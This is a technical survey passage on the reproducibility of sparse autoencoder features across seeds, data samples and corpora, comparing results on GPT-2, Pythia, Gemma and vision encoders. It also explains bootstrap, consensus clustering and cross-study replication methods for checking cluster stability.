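Studies disagree about which types of SAE share the most features across seeds. On GPT-2, Paulo and Belrose found that ReLU and Gated SAEs with an L1 penalty shared more features than TopK SAEs, even at the same level of sparsity. Earlier studies of GPT-2 had found that more than 90 per cent of features recurred in narrower ReLU SAEs. On Pythia and Gemma, Song and colleagues found the reverse, with TopK SAEs sharing more features. The 2025 version of their paper obscured the conflict by attributing the 30 per cent overlap to standard SAEs, when Paulo and Belrose had measured it on TopK SAEs. The published version does not repeat this error.

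Both sides have a theory. Song and colleagues point to the uniqueness theorem discussed earlier, which applies to codes with at most k active features. Paulo and Belrose suggest that TopK makes training more erratic because it is discontinuous. If a feature with a strength of 2 falls from kth place to (k+1)th, its activation drops at once from 2 to 0, whereas a ReLU activation fades out gradually. Neither theory settles the question, because the theorem's conditions don't hold exactly in practice and nobody has isolated the effect of the discontinuity.

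Width affects how many features recur, but probably doesn't explain the reversal. Gerasimov and colleagues used 16,384 features on GPT-2, the same width Song and colleagues used on Pythia, and also found ReLU SAEs more stable than TopK ones, though worse at reconstruction.

Unused features are a more plausible explanation for the gap between standard and TopK SAEs. Song and colleagues' standard SAEs had many unused features, and the most common similarity between matched features was close to zero. If, for example, 45 per cent of the features were unused and had an average similarity of 0.1, the rest would need an average of 0.77 to produce the reported 0.47, which would be close to the TopK score. The true numbers may be less favourable to this explanation, but comparing only active features would probably show a much smaller gap.

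The choice of score could also reverse a ranking, as the digit images show, but it is unlikely to be the whole explanation here. ReLU SAEs stayed ahead at every cosine threshold in Gerasimov and colleagues' experiment, and an SAE type with more close matches at every threshold would normally have the higher average too.

Paulo and Belrose compared SAE types at equal sparsity, whereas Song and colleagues compared each type at its most consistent setting. On Pythia, the best setting for TopK was the smallest k they tried, and the best for the standard SAE was the strongest penalty they tried, so either type might have improved further outside the tested range. On Gemma, both best settings were inside the range, and TopK was still clearly more consistent. This could be partly because k matched the data better, as in the artificial data, but nobody knows how many features a real activation contains.

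"ReLU SAE" refers to different designs in different papers. Many SAEs force their decoder directions to have length 1, but Song and colleagues' standard SAE does not. On the digit images, Jedryszek and Crook compared SAEs with and without this constraint, using the same L1 penalty on activations. The constrained SAEs also started with matching encoder and decoder weights. Together, the two changes raised the share of features with a decoder cosine above 0.7 from 4 to 48 per cent.

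TopK SAEs can differ just as much from each other in stability. On the same layer of Pythia-70M, Jedryszek and Crook's TopK SAEs without a weight penalty had an average cosine similarity of at most 0.32, while those of Lim and colleagues reached 0.79. The dictionaries differed in width by a factor of two, and the amount of training may also have differed. That gap is larger than the one between TopK and standard SAEs in Song and colleagues' table, so the evidence doesn't support a general claim that either type is more stable. Unused features and differences in training probably account for much of the conflict. Confirming this would require training both types on the same model, with the same width and sparsity, until their features stop changing, then scoring them with and without the unused features.

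## What recurring and non-recurring SAE features do in a network

A feature's importance to the network may not depend on how many runs it appears in. Gerasimov and colleagues examined this with the 96 GPT-2 SAEs whose features had an average reappearance rate of about 0.75. Each was a TopK SAE with 16,384 features, 64 of them active per token. All 96 were trained on layer 7 activations from the same billion tokens in the same order, so only their starting weights differed.

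The comparisons are between the stable features, which recur in nearly every run, and the unstable ones, which recur in almost none. They leave out the other 38 per cent of the dictionary, whose average reappearance rate must be about 0.6.

### Removing stable and unstable features

Stable features were active on 0.44 per cent of tokens on average and unstable ones on 0.18 per cent, so removing equal numbers of each would make the stable ones look more important because they are active more often. Gerasimov and colleagues therefore removed four unstable features for every stable one, which more than compensates for the difference in frequency, although some stable features are also much stronger when active.

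They measured the damage in two ways. The first was explained variance, the share of the variation in the activations that the SAE reproduces:

EV = 1 − E‖h − ĥ‖² / E‖h − h̄‖²

Here h is the network's activation, ĥ is the SAE's reconstruction without the removed features, and h̄ is the average activation. The second measure was next-token loss. They replaced GPT-2's original activations with the reduced reconstruction, ran the remaining layers, and measured how much this loss increased.

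Removing unstable features barely changed the explained variance and raised the loss modestly. Removing far fewer stable features worsened both measures much more. The SAE had about 1,600 unstable features, and the comparison removed four of them for every stable one, so it could cover at most about 400 of the roughly 8,500 stable features.

The experiment also measures loss averaged over text, so a feature that is active on one token in a thousand can hardly change the result, even if it matters a great deal on that token. Olah's hope of ruling out lying depends on the worst case, which this experiment doesn't measure.

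Unstable directions seem to help a little with reconstruction. When Gerasimov and colleagues initialized an SAE with features that had high reappearance rates and trained it further, some features moved towards directions that recur less often.

### Word fragments and phrases

Stable and unstable features also respond to different kinds of text. A language model, Qwen3-32B, wrote explanations of the features from text that activated them. Typical unstable features responded to words starting with "Tor" or containing "wr". Typical stable features responded to reflexive pronouns, negations like "no longer", or phrases such as "so as to".

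The table shows how often certain words appeared in the explanations. It includes only features whose explanations predicted their activity reasonably well.

| Word in the explanation | Reappearance rate below 0.05 | 0.05 to 0.10 | 0.90 to 0.95 | 0.95 or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "substring" | 38.9% | 20.9% | 12.1% | 11.3% |
| "starting" | 27.6% | 8.2% | 5.0% | 5.2% |
| "phrase" | 4.1% | 20.5% | 31.3% | 32.0% |

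Much of the change is between the first two columns. Features that recur in 5 to 10 per cent of runs have noticeably different explanations from those that recur in fewer runs, although the second column covers only 220 features. The features that almost never recur may therefore be a distinct group rather than the low end of a smooth range.

Another language model, GPT-5, could detect the difference. Given 100 explanations labelled 0 or 1, but not the meaning of the labels, it correctly labelled 88 of another 100.

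Gerasimov and colleagues don't test why word fragments are unstable. One possible reason is that GPT-2 has about 50,000 tokens, three times as many as the SAE has features, so each run has to group rare fragments and may group them differently. Some of the feature explanations fit this idea. For example, one unstable feature responded to words starting with "wa", "por", "po" or similar letters, which are hard to see as a single concept.

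Stable features also had better explanations on average, and perfect detection scores were about 4.5 times as common among them as among unstable features. But some stable features had poor explanations, and some unstable ones had good explanations, such as the feature for Supreme Court citations that Paulo and Belrose found in only one SAE.

### SAE types, layers and training time

The share of unstable features depends strongly on the type of SAE. These are some of the results for GPT-2 at layer 7, all with 16,384 features:

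| SAE type | Active features per token | Explained variance | Unstable | Stable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU with L1 penalty | 62 | 0.833 | 0.3% | 81.0% |
| ReLU with L1 penalty | 91 | 0.856 | 0.6% | 76.4% |
| TopK | 32 | 0.862 | 5.3% | 61.9% |
| TopK | 64 | 0.892 | 9.8% | 52.2% |
| TopK | 80 | 0.902 | 11.8% | 49.9% |
| JumpReLU | 93 | 0.902 | 3.8% | 60.2% |

With just over 60 active features, the ReLU SAE has almost no unstable features, but it leaves 16.7 per cent of the variance unexplained, compared with 10.8 per cent for TopK. However, JumpReLU matches the best TopK reconstruction with a third as many unstable features, using 93 active features instead of 80. A ReLU SAE with 91 active features explains almost as much variance as a TopK SAE with 32 and is far more stable. Greater stability can therefore come partly with a less sparse code instead of a worse reconstruction.

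In GPT-2, the share of TopK features that were unstable fell with depth, from 22 per cent at layer 4 to 8 per cent at layer 7 and 3 per cent at layer 10. The paper gives both 8.0 and 9.8 per cent for what seems to be the same layer 7 setup, so small differences between settings may not mean much. In Gemma-2-2B, the unstable share was at most about 4 per cent at this width. Stable features were much more likely than unstable ones to have a close counterpart in the next layer's SAE.

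Gerasimov and colleagues trained SAEs on between 10 million and 10 billion tokens. The share of unstable features fell at first, then levelled off at about 8 per cent, while the share of stable features kept growing slowly. The plateau makes it unlikely that the unstable features just need more training.

As a control, they repeated the procedure on an untrained GPT-2 with random weights. Over a wide range of cosine thresholds, hardly any features were stable, so recurrence depends on the activations and not just on this kind of SAE. Automatic explanations were much worse at distinguishing the trained network from the random one, since features of the random network could also get high detection scores.

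In their conference abstract, Gerasimov and colleagues recommend stability as a "practical faithfulness filter and null check". The results from the random network support using it as a null check. Using it as a filter is riskier, because their geometric analysis suggests that unstable features reflect something real.

### When directions change but their subspace recurs

Two runs can describe the same region of activation space with different directions, because a plane has many equivalent bases. To see whether this happens in GPT-2, Gerasimov and colleagues took the unstable directions of one SAE and found the r-dimensional subspace that fits them best, meaning the one that contains as much of their squared length as possible. They then took the unstable directions of another SAE and measured how much of their squared length lies in the first SAE's subspace:

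share = ‖PX‖² / ‖X‖²

The columns of X are the second SAE's unstable directions, and P keeps only the part of each direction that lies in the subspace.

For example, suppose the first SAE has the unstable directions (1, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 0), and the second has (0.6, −0.8, 0) and (−0.8, 0.6, 0). The highest cosine between the two sets is 0.6, so no feature has a match at the usual 0.7 threshold. But all four directions lie in the same plane, so the share is 1. If one of the second SAE's directions were (0.6, −0.64, 0.48) instead, 77 per cent of its squared length would lie in that plane.

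In the real SAEs, a subspace from one run captured the unstable directions of other runs well, although the individual directions almost never recurred. A simple classifier gave further evidence of shared structure. Trained on one SAE to identify unstable features from their directions alone, it worked about equally well on another. Its F1 score, which combines the share of unstable features it finds with the share of its "unstable" labels that are correct, was about 0.7, compared with about 0.2 for labelling every feature unstable.

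The shared region is large, however. The unstable directions had an effective rank (an estimate of how many dimensions they fill) of about 450 to 500 out of GPT-2's 768, compared with about 620 for equally large sets of stable directions. Calling the region "low-rank" therefore makes it sound narrower than it is. A random 500-dimensional subspace would contain 65 per cent of the squared length of an average direction, so overlap with a region this large is much weaker evidence than overlap with a small one.

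The researchers also built a simulation to check that a shared subspace can cause this pattern. They generated data from 100 known directions in 32 dimensions, of which 80 were random and 20 lay in one plane. Each data point was the sum of eight directions. TopK SAEs with different seeds recovered the 80 random features almost perfectly, and these recurred in nearly every run. The 20 features in the plane had a reappearance rate of only about 0.25 and matched the true directions poorly. The subspaces that the SAEs learned for them still overlapped more between runs than random subspaces would.

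The data still contained the true directions in the plane, and Gerasimov and colleagues partly recovered them by correcting for the reconstruction error on points with one active unstable feature and clustering the results. But using this method requires knowing how many directions there are, which nobody knows for a language model.

The match rate of 0.25 in the simulation is probably too low to be explained only by SAEs learning different bases of one plane. Two directions in a plane count as a match at the usual threshold if they are less than about 46 degrees apart. If each SAE had placed 20 directions at random angles in the plane, almost all of them would have had a match in the other runs. The low rate suggests that many of the learned directions lay partly outside the plane, or that the SAEs used only a few features for it.

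Gerasimov and colleagues present this as only one plausible mechanism. They say that neither the simulation nor the overlap proves that every unstable feature in a real network arises this way, and that the exact membership of the two groups depends on their thresholds. *From Plato to Aristotle* (2026) similarly predicts that the starting weights affect agreement on these subspaces less than agreement on single directions within them, but does not test this.

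### Removing a feature and its match

A researcher who edits a network by removing one feature needs to know whether the edit would also work with an SAE from another seed. Karl Li tested this on two vision encoders, DINOv2 and SigLIP, in *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds*. These networks cut an image into patches and represent each patch as a list of numbers that successive layers refine.

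Li trained five ReLU SAEs with an L1 penalty in each of three settings, sampled 128 features from each SAE, and used optimal matching on the decoder directions to match each feature to one in each of the other four SAEs. This gave 2,560 pairs per setting. For each pair, Li subtracted the first feature's contribution from a layer's activations, ran the rest of the encoder, and recorded the change in its output. Li then did the same with the matched feature alone and compared the two changes on 500 images that neither SAE was trained on.

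If δ is the change from removing the first feature and δ′ the change from removing its match, the output error is

ε = Σ‖δ′ − δ‖² / Σ‖δ‖²

where the sums run over the images. An error of 0 means that the two removals have identical effects, and an error of 1 is what a match with no effect would get. A pair passes if the error is at most 0.25. A match whose effect has the right direction but half the right size just passes. If the effects are equally large, they must point within about 29 degrees of each other. This is stricter than the causal similarity of Suvorikova and colleagues, which ignores differences in size.

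| Encoder and layer | SAE features | Active per token | Pairs that pass | Pairs with both cosines above 0.7 | Share of those that pass |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2, layer 6 | 6,144 | 552 | 304 (12%) | 512 | 59% |
| SigLIP, layer 11 | 6,144 | 223 | 1,057 (41%) | 1,338 | 79% |
| DINOv2, layer 11 | 3,072 | 76 | 1,790 (70%) | 2,016 | 89% |

The fifth column counts pairs whose encoder and decoder directions are both similar, much like the rule that Paulo and Belrose use. Every pair that passes is among them, so most of the difference between 12 and 70 per cent comes from how many features have a close counterpart. But 11 to 41 per cent of these close pairs fail, so a count of shared features can overstate how many edits would carry over.

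The three settings differ in layer, encoder, width and sparsity, so the table can't show which of these matters most. The order did not change when Li used a limit of 0.1 or 0.5, and the counts were similar on another 500 images.

Control pairs almost never passed. When Li replaced the second SAE with one whose decoder directions stayed random, none of the 3,200 pairs in any setting passed. When Li kept the trained SAEs but shuffled the matches among the features, none of the 1,536 pairs per setting passed. In two of the settings, Li also trained the second SAE on random data with the same covariance as the real activations, and one of 5,120 pairs passed.

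Li also checked whether a feature's effect might be split among several features in the other SAE. Li used ridge regression, a method for fitting weighted sums, to combine the contributions of all the second SAE's features so that they imitated the first feature as closely as possible. Removing this combination worked for slightly more pairs than removing the match, for example 345 instead of 304 at DINOv2's layer 6. But it worked for almost none of the pairs without a close match, including only two of the 2,048 such pairs at layer 6.

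This is hard to reconcile with a simple version of the subspace explanation. Even if two SAEs span the same subspace, combining features from one may not reproduce a particular feature of the other, because each feature also has its own pattern of activity. A researcher could then get similar results by removing the whole subspace in either SAE, but could not use one SAE to reproduce the effect of removing a single unstable feature from the other. However, Li's evidence comes from vision encoders and ReLU SAEs, and nobody seems to have run the same test on GPT-2's unstable features.

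Li's results partly support the finding that recurring features contribute more. Depending on the setting, between 8 and 58 per cent of the sampled features passed the test with their match in all four other SAEs. In all five SAEs at DINOv2's layer 6, these features reconstructed more of the variance than any of 200 random feature sets of the same size. The same was true of four of the five SigLIP SAEs but only one of the five at DINOv2's layer 11.

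### Why similar directions can have different effects

Removing a feature subtracts its direction multiplied by its activation, so the effect also depends on where in an image the feature is active. Li made this precise by applying the same error formula at the edited layer, before the later layers transform the change. With decoder directions of length 1, the error there is

1 + r² − 2rcρ

Here c is the decoder cosine, ρ is the activation similarity, and r is the overall strength of the matched feature's activations divided by that of the first feature's. The formula comes from expanding the squared difference between the two features' contributions. The terms 1 and r² are the squared sizes of the contributions relative to the first, and the last term accounts for their overlap.

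The error is small only if all three numbers are close to 1. With equal strengths, a decoder cosine of 0.95 and an activation similarity of 0.9, the error is 1 + 1 − 2 × 0.855 = 0.29, which is above the limit of 0.25. Even with the best possible activations, the error is at least 1 − c², where c is the decoder cosine. A pair therefore needs a cosine of about 0.87 to reach 0.25 at the edited layer, well above the usual threshold of 0.7.

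In one check, Li copied each SAE and shuffled the encoder weights among the features, leaving the decoder directions unchanged. Every pair of original and copy had a decoder cosine of exactly 1, but none of the 640 pairs per setting passed the output test. Training can produce a milder mismatch between decoders and behavior. *Reconstruction Converges Before Decoder Reproducibility in Sparse Autoencoders* reports that longer training makes decoder directions agree more across seeds, but agreement in activations and effects lags behind.

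*From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* describes an extreme case in a miniature network with known features. In a poorly trained SAE, 17 of the 22 true features matched an SAE feature with a cosine of at least 0.9, but that SAE feature was never active when the true feature was present. In a well-trained SAE, this still happened for two true features. One cause is that the network can store two features as opposite directions on the same line. The test ignored the sign of the cosine, so one SAE feature could match both, although it was active for only one. Removing that SAE feature had no effect on the other true feature, but steering along the SAE feature's direction still worked.

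The later layers can also change how similar two removals look, but Li found that they rarely change whether a pair passes the full output test. Predicting a pass whenever the error at the edited layer was at most 0.25 was wrong for only 23 to 34 of the 2,560 pairs in each setting. A rule based only on the encoder and decoder cosines was wrong for 57 to 86, even with a decoder threshold of 0.96. Checking a pair at layer 6 of DINOv2 took about a hundredth of a second, compared with about one second for the full output test, so a researcher can screen many pairs quickly and run the full test only on the important ones.

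One of the wrong predictions, for two features in DINOv2, persisted on a third set of images, with an error of 0.178 at the edited layer and 0.451 at the output. The two changes were about equal in size at both points, but the cosine between them fell from about 0.92 to 0.79. The later layers apparently weakened what the two changes shared more than what differed between them. The analysis by Suvorikova and colleagues also implies that this can happen.

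Differences between seeds can also affect experiments that don't match features. *A survey detection channel overrides the pixels in an astronomical foundation model* (2026) reports how well 15 SAEs could steer a network trained on astronomical data by adding a feature's direction to the network's activations. All 15 did better than random directions of the same size, which scored 13.4 per cent. But changing only the seed moved the score by up to 18.4 percentage points, and the SAEs that reconstructed best did not reliably steer best. A comparison of two SAE types with one seed each could therefore easily favour the wrong type.

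## New samples: bootstrap checks, consensus clustering and training data for SAEs

Gerasimov and colleagues trained all 96 of their SAEs on the same billion tokens, so their reappearance rates cannot show which features depend on that particular text. The ideal test is to collect new data and fit the model again. When that is too expensive, researchers usually use the bootstrap, which draws new samples from the original one.

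As in the galaxy study, a bootstrap sample consists of n draws with replacement from the n original data points. Each point has probability (1 − 1/n)ⁿ of never being drawn, which is about 0.37 unless n is very small, so a bootstrap sample contains about 63 per cent of the original points. If the original sample resembles its population, drawing from the sample imitates drawing from the population, so a result that varies a lot between bootstrap samples would probably also vary a lot between new samples from the population.

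### Checking one cluster at a time

Turner and colleagues used the bootstrap mainly to compare whole clusterings of galaxies. Hennig (2007), in *Cluster-wise assessment of cluster stability*, scores each cluster separately, because the same clustering can contain very stable and extremely unstable clusters. The method has four steps:

1. Cluster the original data.
2. Draw a bootstrap sample and cluster it with the same method.
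3. For each original cluster, take the members that occur in the bootstrap sample and find the new cluster that has the highest Jaccard index with them.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 many times and average the indices for each original cluster.

In symbols, the score of cluster C over B bootstrap samples is

score(C) = (1/B) × Σ max |C ∩ C′| / |C ∪ C′|

where the sum runs over the bootstrap samples and the maximum over the clusters C′ found in each one. Suppose a cluster has 20 points, of which 13 occur in a bootstrap sample. If the best-matching new cluster contains 12 of the 13 and three other points, the index is 12/16 = 0.75.

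The R documentation of *clusterboot*, a program for this method, recommends 100 bootstrap samples and gives these guidelines for the average:

| Average Jaccard index | Interpretation |
|---|---|
| 0.85 or more | Highly stable cluster |
| 0.75 to 0.85 | Stable cluster |
| 0.6 to 0.75 | Possible pattern in the data, but it is doubtful which points belong to it |
| Below 0.6 | Cluster not to be trusted |

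In a single bootstrap sample, a cluster counts as dissolved if its index is 0.5 or less. The index is exactly 0.5 if the cluster splits into two equal halves or merges with another cluster of the same size. But when a cluster of 10 points merges with one of 90, the small one scores 0.1 and the large one 0.9, so the large cluster would look highly stable even if this happened in every sample.

A cluster that always scores 0.75 has the same average as one that comes back unchanged half the time and splits into two equal parts the rest of the time. The program also counts how often each cluster dissolves and how often its index exceeds 0.75, and these counts distinguish the two cases.

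Hennig also tried clustering random subsets of the data, which often gave results similar to the bootstrap, and replacing some of the points with random noise, which sometimes gave different information. The program therefore uses both the bootstrap and noise replacement by default. According to the documentation, an inflexible clustering method can produce clusters that are stable but not valid. The k-means division of the galaxies into two groups may be an example.

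### Consensus clustering

Consensus clustering, which Monti and colleagues proposed in 2003, looks at pairs of items instead of whole clusters. A program draws many random subsamples, for example with 80 per cent of the items each, and clusters every subsample. For each pair of items i and j, it then calculates

M(i, j) = (subsamples that put i and j in the same cluster) / (subsamples that contain both)

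The results form a table called the consensus matrix. As a small example, take five points on a line: A at 0, B at 1, C at 4, D at 7 and E at 9. Leaving out one point at a time gives five subsamples, and the best k-means solutions with two clusters are:

| Point left out | Clusters |
|---|---|
| A | {B, C} and {D, E} |
| B | {A, C} and {D, E} |
| C | {A, B} and {D, E} |
| D | {A, B, C} and {E} |
| E | {A, B} and {C, D} |

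Three of the subsamples contain both A and B, and all three put them together, so M(A, B) is 1. Three subsamples also contain both A and C, but only two of them put these points together, so M(A, C) is 2/3. The full matrix is:

| | A | B | C | D | E |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1 | 0.67 | 0 | 0 |
| B | 1 | 1 | 0.67 | 0 | 0 |
| C | 0.67 | 0.67 | 1 | 0.33 | 0 |
| D | 0 | 0 | 0.33 | 1 | 1 |
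| E | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

To get a final clustering, the analyst treats 1 − M as the distance between two items and clusters the items again. In this example, the result is {A, B, C} and {D, E}, the same as k-means on all five points. The matrix also shows that C's membership in its cluster is uncertain. *ClusBoot*, a package on R-universe, calculates similar proportions from bootstrap samples.

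With real data, analysts usually sort the items by cluster and display the matrix as a grid of colours. If every subsample leads to the same division, the grid shows solid blocks along the diagonal and nothing elsewhere. The division then probably doesn't depend on a few particular items or, if each subsample also gets a new random start, on a lucky start. If the blocks are blurred, the sample or the start could be responsible, and rerunning the algorithm on the full data from different random starts helps to show which.

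But clean blocks do not show that the groups are real. They can appear when k-means cuts an elongated cloud that has no clusters, and a single block can combine several real groups when k is too small. Some of the agreement also comes from shared data, because two random subsamples of 80 per cent have about 80 per cent of their items in common.

### Stable clusters of cells

Biologists often use clustering to find cell types. They measure the activity of thousands of genes in each cell, link cells with similar activity in a graph, and divide the graph into clusters with the Leiden algorithm. Leiden processes the cells in random order, so its results vary between runs. The tool scICE runs Leiden many times and reports an inconsistency coefficient, which is 1 divided by the average similarity between the runs. scICE changes the random order but keeps the same cells, so it is closer to the 200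 k-means starts on the galaxies than to Hennig's method.

In *scICER*, Yu, Xu and colleagues (2026) rebuilt the tool in R and tested both versions on 48 real and simulated datasets with known cell labels. They asked for 2 to 20 clusters and called a number of clusters stable if its inconsistency was at most 1.005, which means an average similarity of about 0.995 or more. The number of clusters that best matched the known labels was among the stable ones in 44 datasets with the new version and 41 with the original. Requiring high stability therefore seldom excluded the best number, but it did not show which of the stable numbers was best. In one dataset, the new version found six stable clusters, but one of them combined different types of T cell. When they ran the new version again on that cluster alone, the cluster split into two stable parts.

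They also examined human pancreas cells that different laboratories had measured with different sequencing technologies. In the original data, the cells grouped by technology instead of cell type. After either of two standard corrections, a stable solution with nine clusters agreed well with the known types, with a similarity of 0.90 or 0.91 out of 1. But it did not separate the five rare types, which each made up less than 1 per cent of the cells. The clusters that matched these types had an average precision of only about 20 per cent, so they consisted mostly of other cells.

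Resampling the uncorrected pancreas data would probably have produced the technology groups each time, because every resample would contain cells from the same machines.

### Why new data are stronger evidence

Bootstrap samples carry over chance features of the original sample. If a study happens to include no patients with intermediate values, two groups may seem to have a gap between them. Bootstrap samples can't fill that gap because they contain only patients from the study.

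Bootstrap samples also inherit the measurement errors in the original data. Biologists cannot measure the same cell twice, so Severson, Owen and colleagues (2018) simulate a second measurement in *BEARscc determines robustness of single-cell clusters using simulated technical replicates*. They estimate the error from spike-ins, which are control RNA molecules added to the samples, and test whether the clusters persist when the measurements vary by that error. This tests variation that the bootstrap misses, but it still uses the same cells.

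Using stability to choose a method creates another problem. *Validation of cluster analysis results on validation data* (Ullmann, Hennig and Boulesteix, 2021) compares this to running many statistical tests without correcting for their number. A researcher who tries 20 combinations of algorithm, settings and number of clusters may well find one that looks convincing by chance. Repeatedly splitting the data doesn't prevent this, because every point eventually influences the choice.

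Ullmann and colleagues therefore recommend setting some data aside until the choice is final. The researcher can then check whether the important properties reappear in that data, for example whether one cluster again contains about 80 per cent of the patients, or whether survival times again differ between clusters. Early stability analyses, from 1980 onwards, similarly clustered one half of the data and tried to replicate the result on the other. Later work mostly used stability to select methods.

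Held-out data from one study come from the same hospital and the same machines, so a second study is a harder test. In *Cross-Study Replicability in Cluster Analysis*, Masoero, Thomas and colleagues (2022) propose clustering the first study's dataset and using the result to assign the second dataset's points to clusters. With k-means, each point goes to the nearest centre from the first study. They then cluster the second dataset from scratch and compare its two partitions by the adjusted Rand index.

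One simulation used two datasets of 100 points. The first had three well-separated groups, A, B and C. The second had A, B and a new group, D, which was closer to B than C had been. Bootstrapping the first dataset alone would very probably have given all three of its groups high scores. Across the two datasets, A scored high and C scored essentially zero. B scored lower than A, even though both datasets contained it, because the centres from the first dataset assigned D's points to B.

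A failure to replicate across studies is harder to interpret than a success. If group C doesn't appear in the second study, it could be an accident of the first sample or a real type of patient that the second hospital doesn't treat. If C is also unstable across bootstrap samples of the first dataset, there is less reason to look for an explanation in the second hospital.

### SAEs trained on 1 to 10 per cent of the data

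New text for SAEs is easy to obtain, but training on it takes a lot of compute. In *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026) tested how much data SAEs need. They ran web text through three language models, Gemma-2-2B, Pythia-160M and Qwen3-8B, and trained four types of SAE on the activations. The reference SAEs used 500 million tokens. The others had the same width and sparsity settings but used a random 1, 5 or 10 per cent of those tokens (5, 25 or 50 million).

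To measure reconstruction, Ghosh and colleagues replaced the language model's activations with the SAE's output and checked how well the model still predicted text. A score of 1 means the model predicted as well as with its original activations, and 0 means it predicted as badly as with all activations set to zero. A BatchTopK SAE on Gemma with 16,384 features, about 80 of them active per token, scored 0.979 after training on 5 million tokens, 0.985 after 25 or 50 million, and 0.987 after 500 million. So 1 per cent of the data was enough for almost the full score. Automatic explanations of the features were about as accurate for the SAE trained on 5 million tokens (0.815) as for the reference (0.821).

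The features themselves took much longer to converge. The table shows the percentage that matched a feature of the reference SAE under Paulo and Belrose's strict rule, with both cosines above 0.7:

| Language model | SAE type | 5 million tokens | 25 million | 50 million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | BatchTopK | 2.2 | 16.9 | 28.9 |
| Gemma-2-2B | ReLU | 28.4 | 41.1 | 47.3 |
| Qwen3-8B | BatchTopK | 1.1 | 8.8 | 18.2 |
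| Qwen3-8B | ReLU | 18.6 | 25.2 | 29.5 |
| Pythia-160M | BatchTopK | 1.7 | 8.4 | 14.9 |
| Pythia-160M | ReLU | 23.5 | 29.1 | 32.2 |

Many unmatched features still somewhat resembled a reference feature. For the BatchTopK SAE on Gemma with 5 million tokens, 67 per cent of features had the same partner in the encoder and decoder matchings, and the average decoder cosine was 0.45. On Pythia, 62 per cent of BatchTopK features passed a threshold of 0.3 after 50 million tokens, compared with 15 per cent at 0.7.

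Agreement on a feature's partner is weak evidence that the two features represent the same thing. In one pair with an average cosine between 0.4 and 0.6, the feature from the small sample responded to medical words, especially words about cancer, while its partner responded to mathematical expressions, code and lists. In a pair with an average above 0.8, both features responded to comparative words, such as those followed by "than".

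The 28.9 per cent should ideally be compared with the overlap between two SAEs that both used 500 million tokens but had different seeds. Paulo and Belrose found an overlap of only 30 per cent between seeds on Llama with identical data. The seed seems unlikely to explain the whole difference here, however, because the SAEs in this experiment apparently started from the same weights. In two of the three example pairs that Ghosh and colleagues describe, the matched features have the same position in both dictionaries, which would be extremely unlikely among at least 16,384 features with different starting weights. If the SAEs did share starting weights, the overlap with a new seed could be even lower.

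It is less clear whether the cause is the amount of data or the amount of training. Ghosh and colleagues write that they kept the number of training steps fixed, but also that training used each selected activation only once. These statements are hard to reconcile, because at their batch size of 2,048, 5 million tokens last for about 2,400 steps and 500 million for about 244,000. If the smaller runs had fewer steps, their features may have been less stable because they were trained for less time. Lim and colleagues saw a similar rise in stability with longer training.

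The choice of activations matters as well as their number. Ghosh and colleagues compared random selection with farthest-point sampling, which favours unusual activations by repeatedly picking the one farthest from those already chosen. On Gemma, 5 million activations selected this way had an average length 29 per cent greater than that of the full stream, and the BatchTopK SAE described above scored 0.951 on reconstruction instead of 0.979. But across all models, SAE types and budgets, farthest-point sampling led to more accurate feature explanations in 79 per cent of comparisons.

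### When more data would guarantee the same features

Ghosh and colleagues also prove a theorem about what happens as the amount of data grows. It compares an SAE trained on all the data with one trained on a fixed random fraction, and makes four assumptions:

- **Same objective.** Both runs use the same type of SAE, preprocessing, sparsity rule and loss, and give the same weight to each kind of data.
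- **Statistical consistency.** As the samples grow, the average loss on each sample approaches the expected loss on the whole population, for all possible SAE weights at once.
- **Successful optimisation.** Training gets ever closer to the lowest possible loss on its sample.
- **Identifiability.** All the best solutions for the population have the same encoder and decoder directions, apart from a shared reordering, and any clearly different set of directions has a clearly higher loss.

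Under these assumptions, the distance between the two dictionaries,

d(D, D′) = min ‖D − D′P‖

approaches zero, where D and D′ contain the decoder directions scaled to length 1, and the minimum is over all reorderings P of the features. The same holds for the encoders. The proof has two steps. The second and third assumptions imply that both SAEs come close to the lowest possible loss on the population. By the fourth, an SAE can only do this if its directions are close to the single best set, so the two SAEs must also be close to each other.

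More data directly help only with the second assumption. Local optima violate the third assumption, and ties between dictionaries violate the fourth. Either can leave two SAEs with different dictionaries however large the sample is. The theorem also doesn't specify how much data is enough, so even if all four assumptions hold, it gives no reason to expect a close match after 50 million tokens.

### SAEs and the training corpus

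All of these samples came from one corpus, or collection of text. Using a different corpus is closer to repeating a clustering in another hospital. An SAE trained on children's stories is unlikely to learn a feature for legal citations. In GPT-2, changing the corpus seems to reduce the overlap more than changing the seed does.

The training corpus also affects how closely SAEs trained with different seeds match. Cho, Oh and colleagues (2025), in *FaithfulSAE*, suspected that SAEs become unstable when trained on text that the language model handles poorly. They had each language model generate text for SAE training from only a beginning-of-text marker. They trained pairs of TopK SAEs with different seeds on this text and on other corpora, mostly with 100 million tokens, and counted the features that had a decoder cosine similarity of at least 0.7 under optimal matching between the two SAEs.

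On Pythia 2.8B, SAEs trained with two seeds shared 29 per cent of their features when trained on the model's own text, 22 per cent with either of two collections of instructions and answers, and 13 per cent with a third, FLAN. Cho and colleagues see this as support for their idea, because Pythia had no special training on instructions. Text generated by the smaller Pythia 1.4B also led to a lower overlap, 23 per cent. On Pythia 1.4B, however, only FLAN gave a clearly lower overlap, 61 per cent compared with about 71 per cent for the other three datasets.

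Ordinary web text did not have the same disadvantage. Cho and colleagues compared the generated text with two large general corpora, the Pile and FineWeb:

| Language model | Own text | Pile | FineWeb |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 52.6% | 54.1% | 52.1% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 55.2% | 57.8% | 57.9% |
| Gemma 2B | 38.8% | 38.9% | 42.3% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 18.4% | 22.2% | 22.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 9.1% | 10.7% | 9.4% |

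Training on the models' own text gave the lowest overlap in four of the five models. Cho and colleagues suggest that web text is varied enough to cover what the models can do, and that larger generated datasets might close the gap. Each figure comes from only one pair of seeds, so most of the differences in the table are too small to interpret.

The difference between FLAN and Pythia's own text is much larger, but longer training could narrow it if features settle more slowly on some corpora than on others. Paulo and Belrose trained their Pythia SAEs on 80 times as many tokens.

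## Changing the number of components: topics, clusters and SAE width

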